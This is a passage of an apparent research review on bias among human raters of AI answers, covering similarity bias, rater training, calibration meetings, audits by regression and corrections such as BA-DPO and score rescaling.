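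But poor criteria can do harm. In *RubricBench* (2026), two experienced evaluators of language models chose between answers in 100 cases. They picked the answer the benchmark counted as better 92% of the time with human-written criteria, but only 61% of the time with criteria from Google's Gemini. Some of that gap could arise if the people who wrote the criteria already knew which answers were supposed to win.

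*DARC* (2026), a paper on making models' answers acceptable to people who disagree, used an anchored satisfaction scale from 0 to 10, with example answers that raters could see throughout. The examples may favour a style. If every example of a 10 is in formal English, raters may learn that an answer needs formal English to earn a 10.

For an earlier dataset in the HelpSteer series, described in *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025), raters first scored each answer from 1 to 5 separately for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They then said which answer was better and by how much, with no option to call a tie, and explained the choice in writing.

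The raters' agreement was moderate, with a weighted kappa of 0.489. It rose to 0.843 after the researchers kept the three closest judgments of each pair and dropped pairs on which even those differed widely. Dropping pairs with no clear winner raised it to 0.878. These increases came from discarding disagreement, and discarding it can exaggerate a leaning that most raters share. No comparison group chose without scoring first, so the dataset cannot show whether the separate scores improved agreement.

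Personal taste can also affect the overall choice even when raters give separate scores. When two answers had equal helpfulness scores, the combined judgments still favoured one of them in 45.5% of cases. The preferred answer may have been better in a way that a five-point scale doesn't capture, or it may have suited the raters' taste.

*Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (2026) shows the difference between separate judgments and an overall choice more clearly. Participants gave similar ratings to a person's and an AI model's comments on individual sentences. But when they chose between the two overall, 44% preferred the AI and 23% preferred the person. The researchers attribute this to the AI's style and structure.

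**Hidden irrelevant cues.** Raters for *DARC* did not know which system had written an answer, and software randomised which answer appeared on the left. Both measures are easy to apply, but neither hides a resemblance between the rater and the text. Dialect, for example, is harder to remove from an answer than a name is from a résumé, because the developer would have to rewrite the answer.

Using several independent raters reduces the effect of individual quirks and lets the developer see disagreement. It reduces similarity bias only if the raters' leanings offset one another. Keeping raters from discussing answers before rating them at least prevents one rater's taste from influencing the rest.

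Conway and colleagues found that multiple ratings improved reliability when a formula combined them, but they found no evidence of a benefit when interviewers combined them by judgment. A developer could calculate the winner from the separate scores instead of asking for an overall choice. Suppose a rater gives one answer 5 for correctness, 4 for completeness and 3 for clarity, and gives a second answer, written in the rater's own dialect, 4, 4 and 3. The first answer wins under the formula, even if the rater would have chosen the second.

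But the halo effect can get around a formula. Suppose a rater's score for an answer on criterion k is

score_k = q_k + h · s + e_k

where q_k is quality on that criterion, s is the answer's similarity to the rater, h is how strongly similarity raises every score, and e_k is noise. The average over K criteria is the average quality, plus h · s, plus noise that shrinks with the square root of K if the errors are independent. With four criteria the noise halves, but the similarity term stays the same size. The separate scores remove similarity bias only if judging specific qualities makes h smaller, as Quinn's results suggest it might.

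### What rubrics gain and lose

*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared rubrics directly with overall choices and found that the rubrics did worse. In the study, 51 practising lawyers judged answers to 30 legal tasks. The researchers had instructed Claude Opus 4.6 to write the answers at three levels of quality. For some tasks, the lawyers scored each answer with a detailed rubric written by legal experts, and for others they chose between pairs of answers.

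The lawyers chose the answer from the higher level 66.9% of the time. The rubric scores favoured it only 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half, and scoring with rubrics took more than twice as long. About three-quarters of comparisons on individual criteria were ties, so the rubric scores often did not distinguish between the levels.

The overall choices may have depended on answer length, which counted for little in the rubrics. Better answers tended to be longer, so Yang and colleagues had lawyers judge 300 more pairs in which the lower-quality answer was the longer one. They estimate that length was associated with about 66% of the original preference above chance. If that figure applied to all the choices, removing the part associated with length would leave a success rate of about 56%, close to the 54% for the rubrics. The estimate depends on a simple model of how length affects choices,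 and a thorough legal answer may need to be longer.

The same trade-off could apply to similarity. A rubric may stop raters from rewarding an answer for sounding like them, but also stop them from rewarding qualities it does not list. Yang and colleagues did not measure how much the answers resembled the lawyers, so their study cannot show whether the rubrics reduced similarity bias.

Rubrics also affect AI judges. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) compares existing human scores with scores from models given revised rubrics that included examples and extra context. When the models scored the quality of ideas in one set of school essays, the revisions raised GPT-4o's agreement with people from 0.474 to 0.552 (Kendall's tau, which compares rankings), while Llama's stayed at 0.552. The human raters never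 saw the revised rubrics, so these results do not show whether the changes would help people agree with one another.

### Style as part of the answer

An interviewer can reasonably try to ignore an accountant's accent, because it has little to do with the quality of the accounts. But an AI answer is all text, and users care about its tone, clarity and word choice. A developer could follow Quinn's rubric and leave style out, but the reward model would have no human judgments to learn good style from.

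In an interview, more information about the applicant can displace a first impression based on race or gender. This may not work for AI answers, because the resemblance is in the text that the rater is supposed to examine. Someone who reads two answers on rent control more carefully will understand the arguments better, but will also see more clearly which answer shares their opinion. Careful reading could therefore strengthen similarity bias, although it might also help the rater notice a weak argument for their own side.

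Criteria for style usually need interpretation, so the rater's taste can still affect the rating. In *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026), people without specialist knowledge applied rubrics for objects such as guide canes and traditional boats. They often disagreed on subjective points, such as whether a cane's pattern was "too decorative", and sometimes interpreted a rubric differently than its designer intended. A criterion such as "natural tone" would probably cause the same problem, since many people find their own way of writing natural.

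A more precise rubric can replace the raters' tastes with the tastes of the people who wrote it. Suppose it awards a point for "professional language", and its examples show that this means style A. In the earlier pool, where 70% of raters wrote in style A, the reward gap was 0.16. If the rubric leads every rater to favour style A by 0.4 in log-odds, the gap rises to 0.40. The raters also agree more often, so the data look more reliable even though the bias toward style A is larger.

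People can inspect a written criterion more easily than a rater's private taste. Those who write in style B can read the rubric before data collection begins and ask why "professional" excludes them, but only if the developer shows it to them. The bias may also be in the examples rather than the wording.

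## How training and calibration bring raters to a common standard

Two people can read the same scoring scale and still disagree about what earns a 4. Employers therefore train raters, by warning them about common errors or by teaching them a shared standard through practice cases. Many companies also hold calibration meetings, where managers compare and adjust ratings. These methods can make raters more consistent, but nearly all the research measures agreement or accuracy, not whether raters favour people like themselves.

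### Warning raters about their errors

Rater error training explains common errors such as leniency, halo and similarity bias, and tells raters to avoid them. But a warning alone may do little. *Training Managers to Minimize Rating Errors in the Observation of Behavior* (Latham, Wexley and Pursell, 1975) describes an earlier experiment in which a lecture on rating errors had no effect on supervisors, while a group discussion changed how they rated.

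Latham and colleagues then ran a rare experiment on training people to avoid similarity bias itself. They randomly assigned 60 managers at a large company to a nine-hour workshop, a six-hour group discussion or no training. In the workshop's exercise on similarity, managers read the requirements for a loan officer's job and watched a video of an interviewer who had a lot in common with a below-average applicant. They rated the applicant, guessed the interviewer's rating and discussed both. The rest of the video showed the interviewer praising the applicant to a colleague. Managers in the discussion group heard a definition of each rating error, shared examples from their own lives and worked out solutions together.

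Six months later, all the managers watched a video of an applicant who met the requirements for a job. Half saw a version in which the applicant had a typical middle-class background and attitudes. The other half saw the same person with the background and attitudes of someone the researchers called culturally disadvantaged. The managers rated the applicant from 1 to 9, where 9 was a strong recommendation to hire:

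| Training | Middle-class version | Disadvantaged version | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.9 | 3.4 | 2.5 |
| Group discussion | 4.4 | 4.8 | −0.4 |
| Workshop | 4.7 | 3.7 | 1.0 |

Only the untrained managers' gap was statistically significant, and Latham and colleagues conclude that both kinds of training eliminated the error. However, only ten managers in each group saw each version, so the true gap after the workshop could be anywhere from about −1.2 to 3.2, which includes the untrained managers' 2.5. With the two trained groups combined, training reduced the gap by 2.2 points, just short of statistical significance. The researchers also assumed that the middle-class applicant was more like the managers, without measuring each manager's similarity to the applicant. The untrained managers' gap could therefore reflect a prejudice that people of any background might share.

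The discussion group seems to have overcorrected for another error. Its managers had learned to distrust first impressions, and they apparently relied on last impressions instead. In a separate test, managers watched an interview in which an applicant gave the same good and bad answers in one of two orders. Untrained managers gave nearly the same rating either way (5.8 and 5.6), but those from the discussion group gave 7.0 when the good answers came last and 4.7 when they came first.

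### Why warnings can lower accuracy

In *The Effects of Frame-of-Reference and Rater Error Training*, Stamoulis (1990) explains that error training can teach raters to produce certain patterns of scores. A warning about leniency encourages low scores, and a warning about halo encourages different scores for different qualities. But high scores may be correct, since companies try to hire good people and weak employees often leave. Similar scores across qualities may also be correct, because someone who plans well may communicate well.

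Suppose five employees deserve scores of 4, 4, 5, 3 and 4, and their supervisor gives them 4, 5, 5, 3 and 4. The average error is 0.2 points. After a warning about leniency, the supervisor lowers every score by one point, and the average error rises to 0.8 points.

In a 1980 experiment by Bernardin and Pence, raters who had received error training were less accurate than untrained raters. Error training also did not improve accuracy in two earlier experiments by Borman. Its effects may depend on the method, however. McNeal (2019), in *The Effects of Rater Performance and Perspective on Rating Leniency*, distinguishes training that shows raters a good distribution of scores from training that only describes the errors and tells raters to avoid them. In Woehr and Huffcutt's 1994 meta-analysis, the second kind reduced leniency slightly, by 0.21 standard deviations.

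The supervisor's mistake would cancel out in a comparison of two AI answers, but a warning about similarity could do more damage. Suppose a rater favours answers in their own dialect by 0.4 in log-odds and, after a warning, marks familiar-sounding answers down by 0.6. When two answers are equally good, this rater will now choose the one in their own dialect 45% of the time instead of 60%, which is a smaller bias in the opposite direction.

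### A frame-of-reference session

In 1981, Bernardin and Buckley proposed teaching raters what good and bad work looks like, instead of which score patterns to avoid. Stamoulis describes how their frame-of-reference training would work:

1. The company identifies supervisors whose standards differ from its own.
2. These supervisors read a job description and discuss the duties and the qualifications the job requires.
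3. They read three accounts of someone doing the job. Workers and supervisors have already rated these accounts as outstanding, average and unsatisfactory.
4. They score each account on scales that describe the behaviour each score requires, and justify their scores.
5. The trainer gives the correct scores and explains the reasons for them.
6. The group discusses any remaining differences.

Suppose a supervisor gives a shop assistant 5 for customer service because the assistant chatted warmly with a customer, even though the assistant forgot the customer's refund. The trainer explains that the correct score is 3, because a 5 requires solving the customer's problem. This teaches the supervisor how to judge that behaviour, which a general warning about leniency would not.

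Most early experiments used a shorter version. In five of the six that Stamoulis reviews, the trainees were undergraduates, and none of the six singled out people with unusual standards. Training ranged from 30 minutes with one practice case to two days with two practice cases.

In Woehr and Huffcutt's meta-analysis, frame-of-reference training improved rating accuracy by 0.83 standard deviations, which would make the average trained rater more accurate than about 80% of untrained raters. But that estimate was based on only six results, and the training's effects on halo (0.13) and leniency (0.15) were small.

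Roch, Woehr and colleagues (2012), in *Rater training revisited*, included more than four times as many studies. Their analysis uses a distinction that the psychologist Lee Cronbach made in 1955 between four kinds of accuracy. Let x_ij be the score a rater gives person i on dimension j, and t_ij the expert score. The error divides into four parts:

x_ij − t_ij = E + P_i + D_j + R_ij

E is the rater's average error over all scores. P_i is the additional error for one person across all dimensions, D_j is the additional error for one dimension across all people, and R_ij is what remains. Roch and colleagues found that training improved all four, according to McNeal, who also lists the effect on raters' memory of what they had seen:

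| Kind of accuracy | What the rater has to judge correctly | Effect of training (standard deviations) | Number of results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elevation (E) | The overall level of the scores | 0.41 | 21 |
| Differential elevation (P) | Who is better overall | 0.45 | 20 |
| Stereotype accuracy (D) | Which dimensions the group is better at | 0.49 | 18 |
| Differential accuracy (R) | Each person's own strengths and weaknesses | 0.44 | 28 |
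| Observational accuracy | What each person did | 0.88 | 9 |

If the "people" are two AI answers, E and D_j are the same for both, so they cancel when a rater compares the answers. The relevant effects are therefore 0.45 for judging which answer is better overall and 0.44 for judging each answer's particular strengths. An effect of 0.45 would make the average trained rater more accurate than about 67% of untrained raters.

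Practice may account for part of the benefit. In some early experiments, only the frame-of-reference group received practice and feedback, and in two of them it also trained longer than the comparison groups. *Rater training*, which isolated the components of training and used a more rigorous control group, found that repeated practice ratings improved accuracy.

Stamoulis tested Bernardin and Buckley's idea that training should mainly help people with unusual standards. Training improved three of Cronbach's four kinds of accuracy, but people with unusual standards showed no sign of gaining more than others. A company that trained only its outliers might therefore miss improvements among everyone else.

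The training does not always work. In *The effect of rater training on the reliability and validity*, Maniar randomly assigned 47 surgeons to frame-of-reference training or no training before they assessed trainees' stitching and knot-tying. Training had no significant effect, but an experiment with so few raters would miss a true effect of 0.45 about two-thirds of the time.

Rater training has had disappointing results in ordinary workplaces. *Getting Rid of Performance Ratings* (Adler, Campion and colleagues, 2016) reports a debate on whether companies should abolish ratings. The side in favour of abolition accepted that frame-of-reference training makes raters agree a bit more, but argued that no form of rater training has markedly improved ratings in organisations. In its view, supervisors mostly know how to rate accurately but have other reasons not to. For example, practice at rating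 written accounts will not stop a supervisor from inflating a rating to avoid a quarrel.

### Calibration meetings

Calibration meetings take place after supervisors have rated their employees. *The Role of Calibration Committees in Subjective Performance Evaluation Systems* (2019) studies these meetings at a large multinational company. The researchers' summary in Strategic Finance, *Employee appraisals and the calibration process*, explains that the committees usually consisted of managers one level above the supervisors. The committees agreed on what each score required, then reviewed the ratings of all employees who shared a bonus pool.

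Over three years, the committees lowered about 20% of all ratings and raised about 5%. They tended to lower ratings from generous supervisors and raise ratings from harsh ones, so ratings became more consistent and less lenient. Calibrated ratings can match other measures of job performance more closely than the original ratings, although managers may discuss those measures in the meeting.

In Emory Business' *Performance ratings* (2018), Karen Sedatole, one of the researchers, answers "yes and no" to whether such committees work. One drawback was that the final ratings bunched around the middle, which made it harder to identify the best employees.

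These results measure consistency and leniency, and similarity bias can remain even when both improve. Suppose a supervisor gives a 5 to each of four employees who share the supervisor's background and a 3 to each of four equally good employees who don't. The supervisor's average is 4, so a committee looking for unusually generous or harsh supervisors would have no reason to intervene. The committees were also less likely to change the ratings of employees further below them in the hierarchy, whom the supervisors knew better than the committees did. This makes good use of the supervisors' knowledge, but it also means that favouritism towards those employees gets less scrutiny.

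Strategic Finance reports that higher-performing employees generally considered the system fair, while lower-performing ones believed it involved favouritism. The company took this as evidence that the system was working. But the same pattern could arise if favouritism determined the ratings, because the people who benefited would have little reason to complain.

Supervisors also learned from the committees. If a committee had lowered an employee's rating, the supervisor generally gave that employee a lower rating the next time. This spreads the committees' standards through the company, along with any bias their members share.

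### Accountability and pressure to conform

Supervisors in a calibration meeting may have their own interests. Bol, de Aguiar and Lill (2019), in *Peer-Level Calibration of Performance Evaluation Ratings*, studied meetings in which supervisors helped calibrate their own employees' ratings. They found that supervisors used the meetings strategically and that their incentives helped predict which employees gained or lost. In an online experiment, *Calibration Committees and Rating Distribution Guidance Effects on Leniency Bias* found some evidence that supervisors rate more leniently when they expect a committee of their peers to review the ratings, possibly to leave room to negotiate.

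Consequences for supervisors could discourage them from strategically inflating ratings. At a professional services firm studied in *How calibration committees can mitigate performance evaluation bias* (2020), supervisors who did this received lower ratings themselves. Those who distinguished more clearly between employees were more likely to be promoted.

Having to answer for a rating can also make people defer to a superior. In an experiment described in *The social context of accountability*, 191 women rated an interviewer's performance. Some expected feedback on how they justified their ratings, and some expected a reward for accuracy. Half the participants also heard that a supervisor had rated the interviewer poorly. Accountable participants who knew the supervisor's opinion gave lower ratings than the other groups, and the overall level of their scores was less accurate. Harari and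 Rudolph (2017) reviewed research on rater accountability in a meta-analysis, *The effect of rater accountability on performance ratings*.

A senior manager who speaks first in a calibration meeting could have the same effect. Participants might agree out of deference, even if their own judgments differ. Recording each person's rating and reasons before the discussion would at least preserve the original disagreement.

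### Training people who judge AI answers

People who compare AI answers go through similar procedures. OpenAI's screening test for InstructGPT, like the first step of a frame-of-reference session, identified people whose judgments differed from the researchers'. OpenAI used the results to decide whom to hire, whereas Bernardin and Buckley would have trained those people.

OpenAI trained the raters it hired during onboarding, gave them detailed instructions for each task, and answered their questions in a shared chat room. Nobody compared raters who had this support with raters who did not, so its effect is unknown. The unscreened raters agreed at least as often as the screened ones, so screening was apparently unnecessary for agreement.

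More recent projects have set a common standard at different stages. In Lambert's account of data contracts, early batches serve mainly for calibration. The developer can compare the raters' choices with its own and explain the differences. *DARC* (2026) used scored examples to guide raters while they worked. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) applied its filter afterwards, which made the dataset more consistent but did not train the raters.

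Developers can also mix in test questions, which are comparisons whose correct answer they have already decided. These help catch careless raters when the answer is clear, for example because one response gets a date wrong. If raters learn which questions they got wrong, the questions also train them. Suppose 20 test questions contain equally good answers in styles A and B, and the answer key always favours A. Raters who choose their own style 60% of the time will receive 12 corrections if they write in style B and 8 if they write in style A, and each correction teaches them to prefer style A.

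Paid raters may learn such lessons more thoroughly than supervisors do. A supervisor may have to work for years with an employee who resents a low score, while a rater who could lose work by failing test questions has a strong reason to learn the answer key, even if they disagree with it. Training could therefore also pass on the trainers' leanings more effectively to raters than to supervisors.

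Feedback on disagreement is more useful if it can also change the standard. A developer could show raters a comparison they disagreed on and ask each side for its reasons. If one rater noticed a mistake that everyone else missed, the developer should correct the answer key. If the only reason is that an answer "sounds more professional", the raters can discuss whether that matters to users. The experiment on accountability suggests that raters should give their reasons before they hear what the developer thinks.

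### When the experts share a leaning

Suppose four raters score two equally good answers, one in style A and the other in style B. The first rater scores the style A answer 2 points higher than the style B answer, the second scores it 1 point higher, the third 1 point lower and the fourth 2 points lower. On average, the raters favour neither style, but two would choose each answer, so only two of the six possible pairs of raters agree.

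A panel of experts who all write in style A then scores the style A answer one point higher, and the trainer teaches those scores as correct. If training works perfectly, all four raters adopt the experts' scores, so all six pairs of raters agree and every rater's measured accuracy is perfect. But the average preference for style A has risen from zero to one point, although the answers are still equally good.

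The effect sizes for frame-of-reference training cannot rule this out, because those studies measure accuracy as closeness to expert scores. In some experiments, the experts were just three graduate students who agreed on the scores together. A panel of similar people can easily share a taste without noticing it.

In practice, training would not erase every personal difference, and it can correct mistakes such as treating a long answer as a thorough one. If the developer wants raters to judge as it would, it may even accept the experts' taste as part of the standard. But if the data should represent a wider public, the training has introduced a shared leaning in place of individual ones that cancelled out.

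Experts from different backgrounds could prevent this if the panel is balanced on the trait in question. If three experts favour style A by a point and three favour style B by a point, their average score treats the styles as equal. With four experts on one side and two on the other, the average favours the majority's style by a third of a point, and a simple vote always marks that style as correct. As in a calibration meeting, the experts should record their scores before discussing them.

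The developer could also limit practice cases to those on which experts with different writing styles agree. These can teach raters to recognise factual errors or missing steps without teaching them a preferred tone. To teach raters that style should not affect a score, a trainer could present the same answer in both styles with the same correct score, much as Latham and colleagues showed two versions of one applicant. The training should also include cases where the better answer is in the rater's own style, so that raters don't learn to mark down answers that sound familiar.

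## How to detect and correct the bias in a preference dataset

Most preference datasets record what raters chose but not how the raters write or what they believe, so a developer who wants to measure similarity bias has to collect some new judgments. These can show how much resemblance sways the raters, and the developer can then decide whether to correct the main dataset. To make any correction, the developer must decide which preferences are bias and which are taste.

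### Collecting the judgments

Suppose a developer wants to know whether raters favour answers in their own style of English. An audit could work like this:

1. Recruit raters who write in different styles, including styles that are rare in the usual pool.
2. Before they see any answers, ask for a sample of their writing and their opinions on subjects that the answers will cover.
3. Choose pairs of answers that differ in style. Some should have the same content in two styles, and some should contain a known mistake.
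4. Have every rater judge the same pairs, in random order and with the left and right positions randomised.
5. Use a metric or independent judges to score how closely each answer resembles each rater's sample or opinions.
6. Estimate how much a difference in similarity changes the raters' choices.

The last step is a logistic regression. For rater i and a pair p with answers y and y′,

log-odds that i picks y = α_p + (b + v_i) · Δs_ip, where Δs_ip = s(i, y) − s(i, y′)

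Each pair p has one effect, α_p, which is the same for all raters. The average weight that raters give to similarity is b, and rater i's weight differs from that average by v_i.

### How the pair effect removes quality

In the earlier example, y′ was better by 0.5, but y resembled the rater more closely (0.9 against 0.2). With b = 1, that rater's log-odds of picking y are −0.5 + 0.7 = 0.2, a 55% chance. For a second rater with the similarities swapped (0.2 for y and 0.9 for y′), the log-odds are −0.5 − 0.7 = −1.2, a 23% chance. The two raters' log-odds differ by 1.4, and they would still differ by 1.4 if y′ were better or worse by 2, because quality adds the same amount to both.

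Disagreements between two raters show the same thing without any estimate of quality. If exactly one of them picks y, the probability that it is rater 1 is

sigmoid( b · (Δs_1p − Δs_2p) )

The pair effect α_p has cancelled out. In the example, the rater who resembles y picks y in 80% of disagreements, compared with 50% if similarity had no effect. Conditional logistic regression uses these comparisons within each pair. It is safer when few people judge each pair, because an ordinary regression that estimates every α_p exaggerates b, giving twice the true value when there are two raters per pair.

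*Trimming of extreme votes and favoritism* (Krumer, Otto and Pawlowski, 2026) applies this design to 29,383 scores from freestyle skiing, where judges from different countries score the same run from 0 to 100. In the seasons up to 2018, judges gave skiers from their own country 0.43 points more than the rest of the panel did in men's events and 0.58 points more in women's. A better run raises every judge's score, so the quality of the runs cannot explain the gap. The regressions also account for judges who are generally harsh or generous.

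The pair effect absorbs quality and any taste that all the raters share, including a shared similarity bias. If everyone in the audit writes in style A, Δs is the same for all of them and the regression can't estimate b. The audit therefore needs raters who write in other styles, even if the usual pool has none. The developer can then multiply b by the usual pool's average Δs to get that pool's leaning. If b is 0.4 and Δs is 1 for style A writers and −1 for style B writers, a pool with 70% style A writers has an average Δs of 0.4 and the same leaning of about 0.16 as before.

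### What can still distort the estimate

Any effect that depends on how much a rater resembles an answer can be mistaken for similarity bias. For example, raters may prefer an answer with familiar wording because it is easier to follow. The developer could ask raters a few factual questions about each answer to see who understood it, then check whether b shrinks among those who understood both answers.

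Expertise in a dialect can make b too large, if native speakers appreciate good phrasing that outsiders overlook, or too small, if they catch mistakes that outsiders miss. Pairs with planted mistakes help detect this expertise. If both answers are in the same dialect, similarity favours neither, so if native speakers spot the mistakes more often, the reason must be something else, probably expertise.

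Raters' other tastes, such as a liking for detail, may correlate with their style. Using pairs of answers with identical content avoids this problem. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) created some in *BA-DPO* by signing the same answer with two different names. Changing the style of a whole answer without changing its content is harder, so someone should check the rewritten versions for lost information and exaggerated dialect.

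Working conditions can also differ between groups. If most style B writers work for a vendor with exhausting shifts, fatigue could look like an effect of style. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that datasets rarely include workload, breaks or the material a rater saw beforehand. Auditors can record these and give all raters similar schedules.

Perceived similarity is a poor substitute for similarity measured beforehand, because liking an answer can make a rater feel similar to it. A regression on perceived similarity can then show an effect even if b is zero. The pair effect cannot remove this false effect, because raters who differ in how much they like an answer also differ in how similar they feel to it.

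An experiment with personalised chatbots shows how inaccurate such impressions can be. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked people which of four models' opening replies they preferred and which felt most personalised to them. The two choices matched 79.4% of the time. The model whose instructions described the user was the least likely to be picked as most personalised, while one trained on everyone's pooled preferences was the second most likely. It is still worth asking raters about perceived similarity after they choose, to check whether they notice the resemblance that the metric detects.

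Measured similarity, by contrast, can understate the bias, because random error in the metric pulls b towards zero. If half of the variation in Δs between raters is error, the estimate will be about half the true value of b. A null result from a crude metric is therefore weak evidence that raters are unbiased.

### How many raters an audit needs

Suppose 100 raters each judge 100 pairs of roughly equal quality, with Δs = 1 for half the raters and −1 for the rest. The standard error of b would be about 0.02 if the 10,000 choices were independent, but they aren't, because raters differ in how strongly they favour their own style. If their weights have a standard deviation of 0.8, as in Ferrara and colleagues' simulation, the standard error is about 0.08. Leaving v_i out of the regression would hide this uncertainty, as older interview studies did when they treated one interviewer's ratings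 as independent.

Adding raters reduces the standard error more than collecting extra judgments from the same raters. If 1,000 raters judged 10 of the pairs each, the standard error would fall to about 0.03. At 50 cents per judgment, either design costs $5,000, though the one with more raters also needs 1,000 writing samples. Pairs with an obvious winner add little information because everyone chooses the same answer.

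### Why consistency checks miss the bias

Developers more often check whether raters are consistent, for example by showing them the same item twice. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between. In their example, 5% repetition adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. These checks can expose judgments that have little basis. One PRISM participant rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

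Removing inconsistent raters can change a dataset's conclusions, but it probably reverses fewer than the 18.6% of verdicts that Ghafouri and colleagues report. Their figure comes from PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of 150 prompts. The paper's appendix lists 17 reversals when only the more consistent half of the raters are counted and 11 when only the less consistent half are. These add up to 28 of 150, or 18.7%, so the reported figure probably combines the two. If so, keeping only the more consistent half reversed about 11% of verdicts. The 13.2-point shift in average ratings is also the gap between the two halves, so removing the less consistent half would move the overall average by only about 6.6 points.

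The measure of consistency is also debatable. It compares how much a person's ratings vary within a theme, such as self-harm, with how much they vary across random sets of prompts. A careful rater who gives a mild prompt 20 and a severe one 90 within the same theme could look inconsistent. More consistent raters also tended to rate prompts as more harmful (a correlation of −0.65 between inconsistency and average harm rating), so filtering out inconsistent raters makes the dataset stricter, whether or not the stricter ratings are better.

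Ghafouri and colleagues tested whether gender, ethnicity, age, education, income, politics and several other traits predicted inconsistency among 97 of the raters, and none had more than a small effect. A developer therefore cannot screen out inconsistent raters by background. This result does not show whether background predicts similarity bias, because a rater can be biased and perfectly consistent.

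Consistency checks may favour biased raters. Suppose a rater picks the answer in their own dialect 90% of the time when two answers are equally good. On a repeated pair, this rater will make the same choice 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). A rater with no dialect preference, picking at random, will do so only 50% of the time. A rule that removes raters who repeat fewer than 70% of their choices would drop the unbiased rater and keep the biased one. Adding a tie option would help, as would repeating only pairs that clearly differ in quality.

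Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that consistent raters may still misread the criteria. Their most thorough checks add interviews and tests of whether different groups respond differently to the same item, and cost at least 50% more. The group tests are closer to a similarity audit than repeated items are.

### What each correction treats as bias

Once an audit has found a leaning, the developer can choose between several corrections. They make different assumptions about what to remove:

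| Correction | What it treats as bias | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Remove inconsistent raters | Judgments that change without good reason | Any steady preference, including similarity bias |
| Adjust for a declared feature | The raters' shared preference for that feature, above a level the developer chooses | Preferences for all other features |
| Rescale each rater's scores | Leniency and differences in how widely raters spread their scores | The order of the answers |
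| Balance or reweight the pool | The effect of having too many or too few raters from a group | The average preference of the target population |
| Personalise the model | Other people's preferences | Everything the individual user prefers |

None of these separates a rater's similarity bias from the rater's other tastes.

### Adjusting for a declared feature

Bias-Adjusted DPO (BA-DPO), the method that Ferrara and colleagues propose, lets a developer declare a feature that should not influence training, such as formal English. Let δ(y) be 1 if an answer has the feature and 0 if not. The probability that rater k prefers y to y′ is then

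sigmoid( r(y) − r(y′) + θ_k · [δ(y) − δ(y′)] )

where θ_k is the rater's bias towards the feature. Training estimates these biases along with the policy. A choice that fits the rater's bias changes the policy less than usual, and a choice that goes against it changes the policy more. If both answers have the feature, or neither does, the formula is the same as in ordinary DPO.

Votes alone cannot show how much of a shared preference is bias. Suppose two raters favour formal English by 0.6 and 0.2. We could record biases of 0.6 and 0.2 and give formality no reward, or record biases of 0.4 and 0 and give formality a reward of 0.2. Both options predict exactly the same choices. Ferrara and colleagues prove that, as long as the raters' judgments overlap enough to link them all, the votes determine the differences between raters (0.4 here) but not the common level of bias.

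The developer has to set that level, and the choice can strongly affect the policy. With a penalty strength of 0.1, for example, moving 0.2 from bias to reward multiplies the policy's odds of using formal English by 7.4. By default, the trained policy uses the feature about as often as the starting model did, so it keeps any leaning that model had. The developer can instead set a target, such as using each of two styles half the time.

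Ferrara and colleagues tested the method by planting a known bias. They signed AI answers with first names that suggested a Black or White woman or man. Sixty simulated raters then voted on pairs of answers, with four votes per pair. On average, the raters favoured women's names and Black names by about 1.0 in log-odds, although one group of 20 favoured White names. The starting model signed with each kind of name about equally often.

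Ordinary DPO made a small model sign with a woman's name 96% of the time and a Black name 99% of the time. The simplest version of BA-DPO, which estimates one shared bias per feature instead of one per rater, reduced these figures to 55% and 61%. Across two models and two versions of the method, BA-DPO removed 81% to 95% of the shift. Estimating each rater's bias separately hardly changed the policy, but the estimates correlated with the planted biases at 0.95 and 0.98, which makes the method useful for auditing as well as correction. But the simulated raters followed the same formula that the method fits, so real raters are a harder test.

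For that test, the researchers used 30,847 judgments by MultiPref's 227 raters and declared length to be the unwanted feature. Ordinary DPO lengthened the small model's answers from 289 to 385 tokens on average, and BA-DPO removed about half of the increase. Removing all of it might not be better, since a longer answer is sometimes more useful.

The researchers therefore also compared how well each policy's implied scores predicted raters' choices when the answers differed greatly in length and when they did not. A policy that has learned to favor length predicts better when the lengths differ greatly. For the small model, this advantage was 12.6 percentage points under DPO and no more than 2 under BA-DPO. When formatting was the declared feature, the advantage fell from 6.6 points to almost zero. In the larger model, BA-DPO reduced both advantages by at least half.

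The policy keeps any biased feature that nobody declares, and correcting a different feature can make it worse. For example, a method designed only to limit length, used at its published strength, shortened the small model's answers to 138 tokens but increased the share with formatting from 62% under DPO to 70%.

None of these tests measures whether raters favour answers like themselves. Ferrara and colleagues know of no public preference dataset that has both identifiable raters and answers with markers of gender or race, so they built their own. They suggest a dataset with different language varieties or personas as the next step.

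A direct correction for similarity would replace θ_k · δ(y) with b · s(k, y), using the raters' writing samples. Because each answer resembles some raters' writing more than others', developers could then estimate b from the votes. The votes still could not show whether a taste that all raters share, such as a liking for formal English, is bias. Ferrara and colleagues did not test this correction. They advise developers to treat estimates of individual raters' bias as personal data.

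### Rescaling each rater's scores

Raters who score answers on a scale use it differently. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, corrects for this by predicting rater j's score for an answer as

α_j · r + β_j

where r is the reward model's score, β_j is the rater's leniency, and α_j is how far apart the rater places good and bad answers. This is a form of score adjustment. Estimates for people with few ratings are unreliable, so the method pulls them towards the average. With the variances that Raj reports for PRISM, a rater who seems 10 points more generous than average after six ratings counts as about 5.6 points more generous. After 60 ratings, the same rater would count as about 9.3 points more generous.

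On 1,394 PRISM participants, the method reduced the typical prediction error by 8.58%, from 25.5 to 23.3 points on the 100-point scale. Most of this reduction came from adjusting for leniency, which alone reduced the error by 7.46%. On conversations not used for fitting, the full method reduced the error by 5.88%.

This correction cannot remove similarity bias from comparisons. Suppose two answers have reward scores of 2.0 and 0.5. A rater with a slope of 10 and an offset of 50 should give them 70 and 55, and one with a slope of 5 and an offset of 70 should give them 80 and 72.5. Both raters should rate the first answer higher, as should any rater with a positive slope. If its reward score was higher only because it was in the raters' favourite style, the correction leaves that advantage in place. In Raj's test, the model ordered 68.34% of pairs correctly both before and after the correction.

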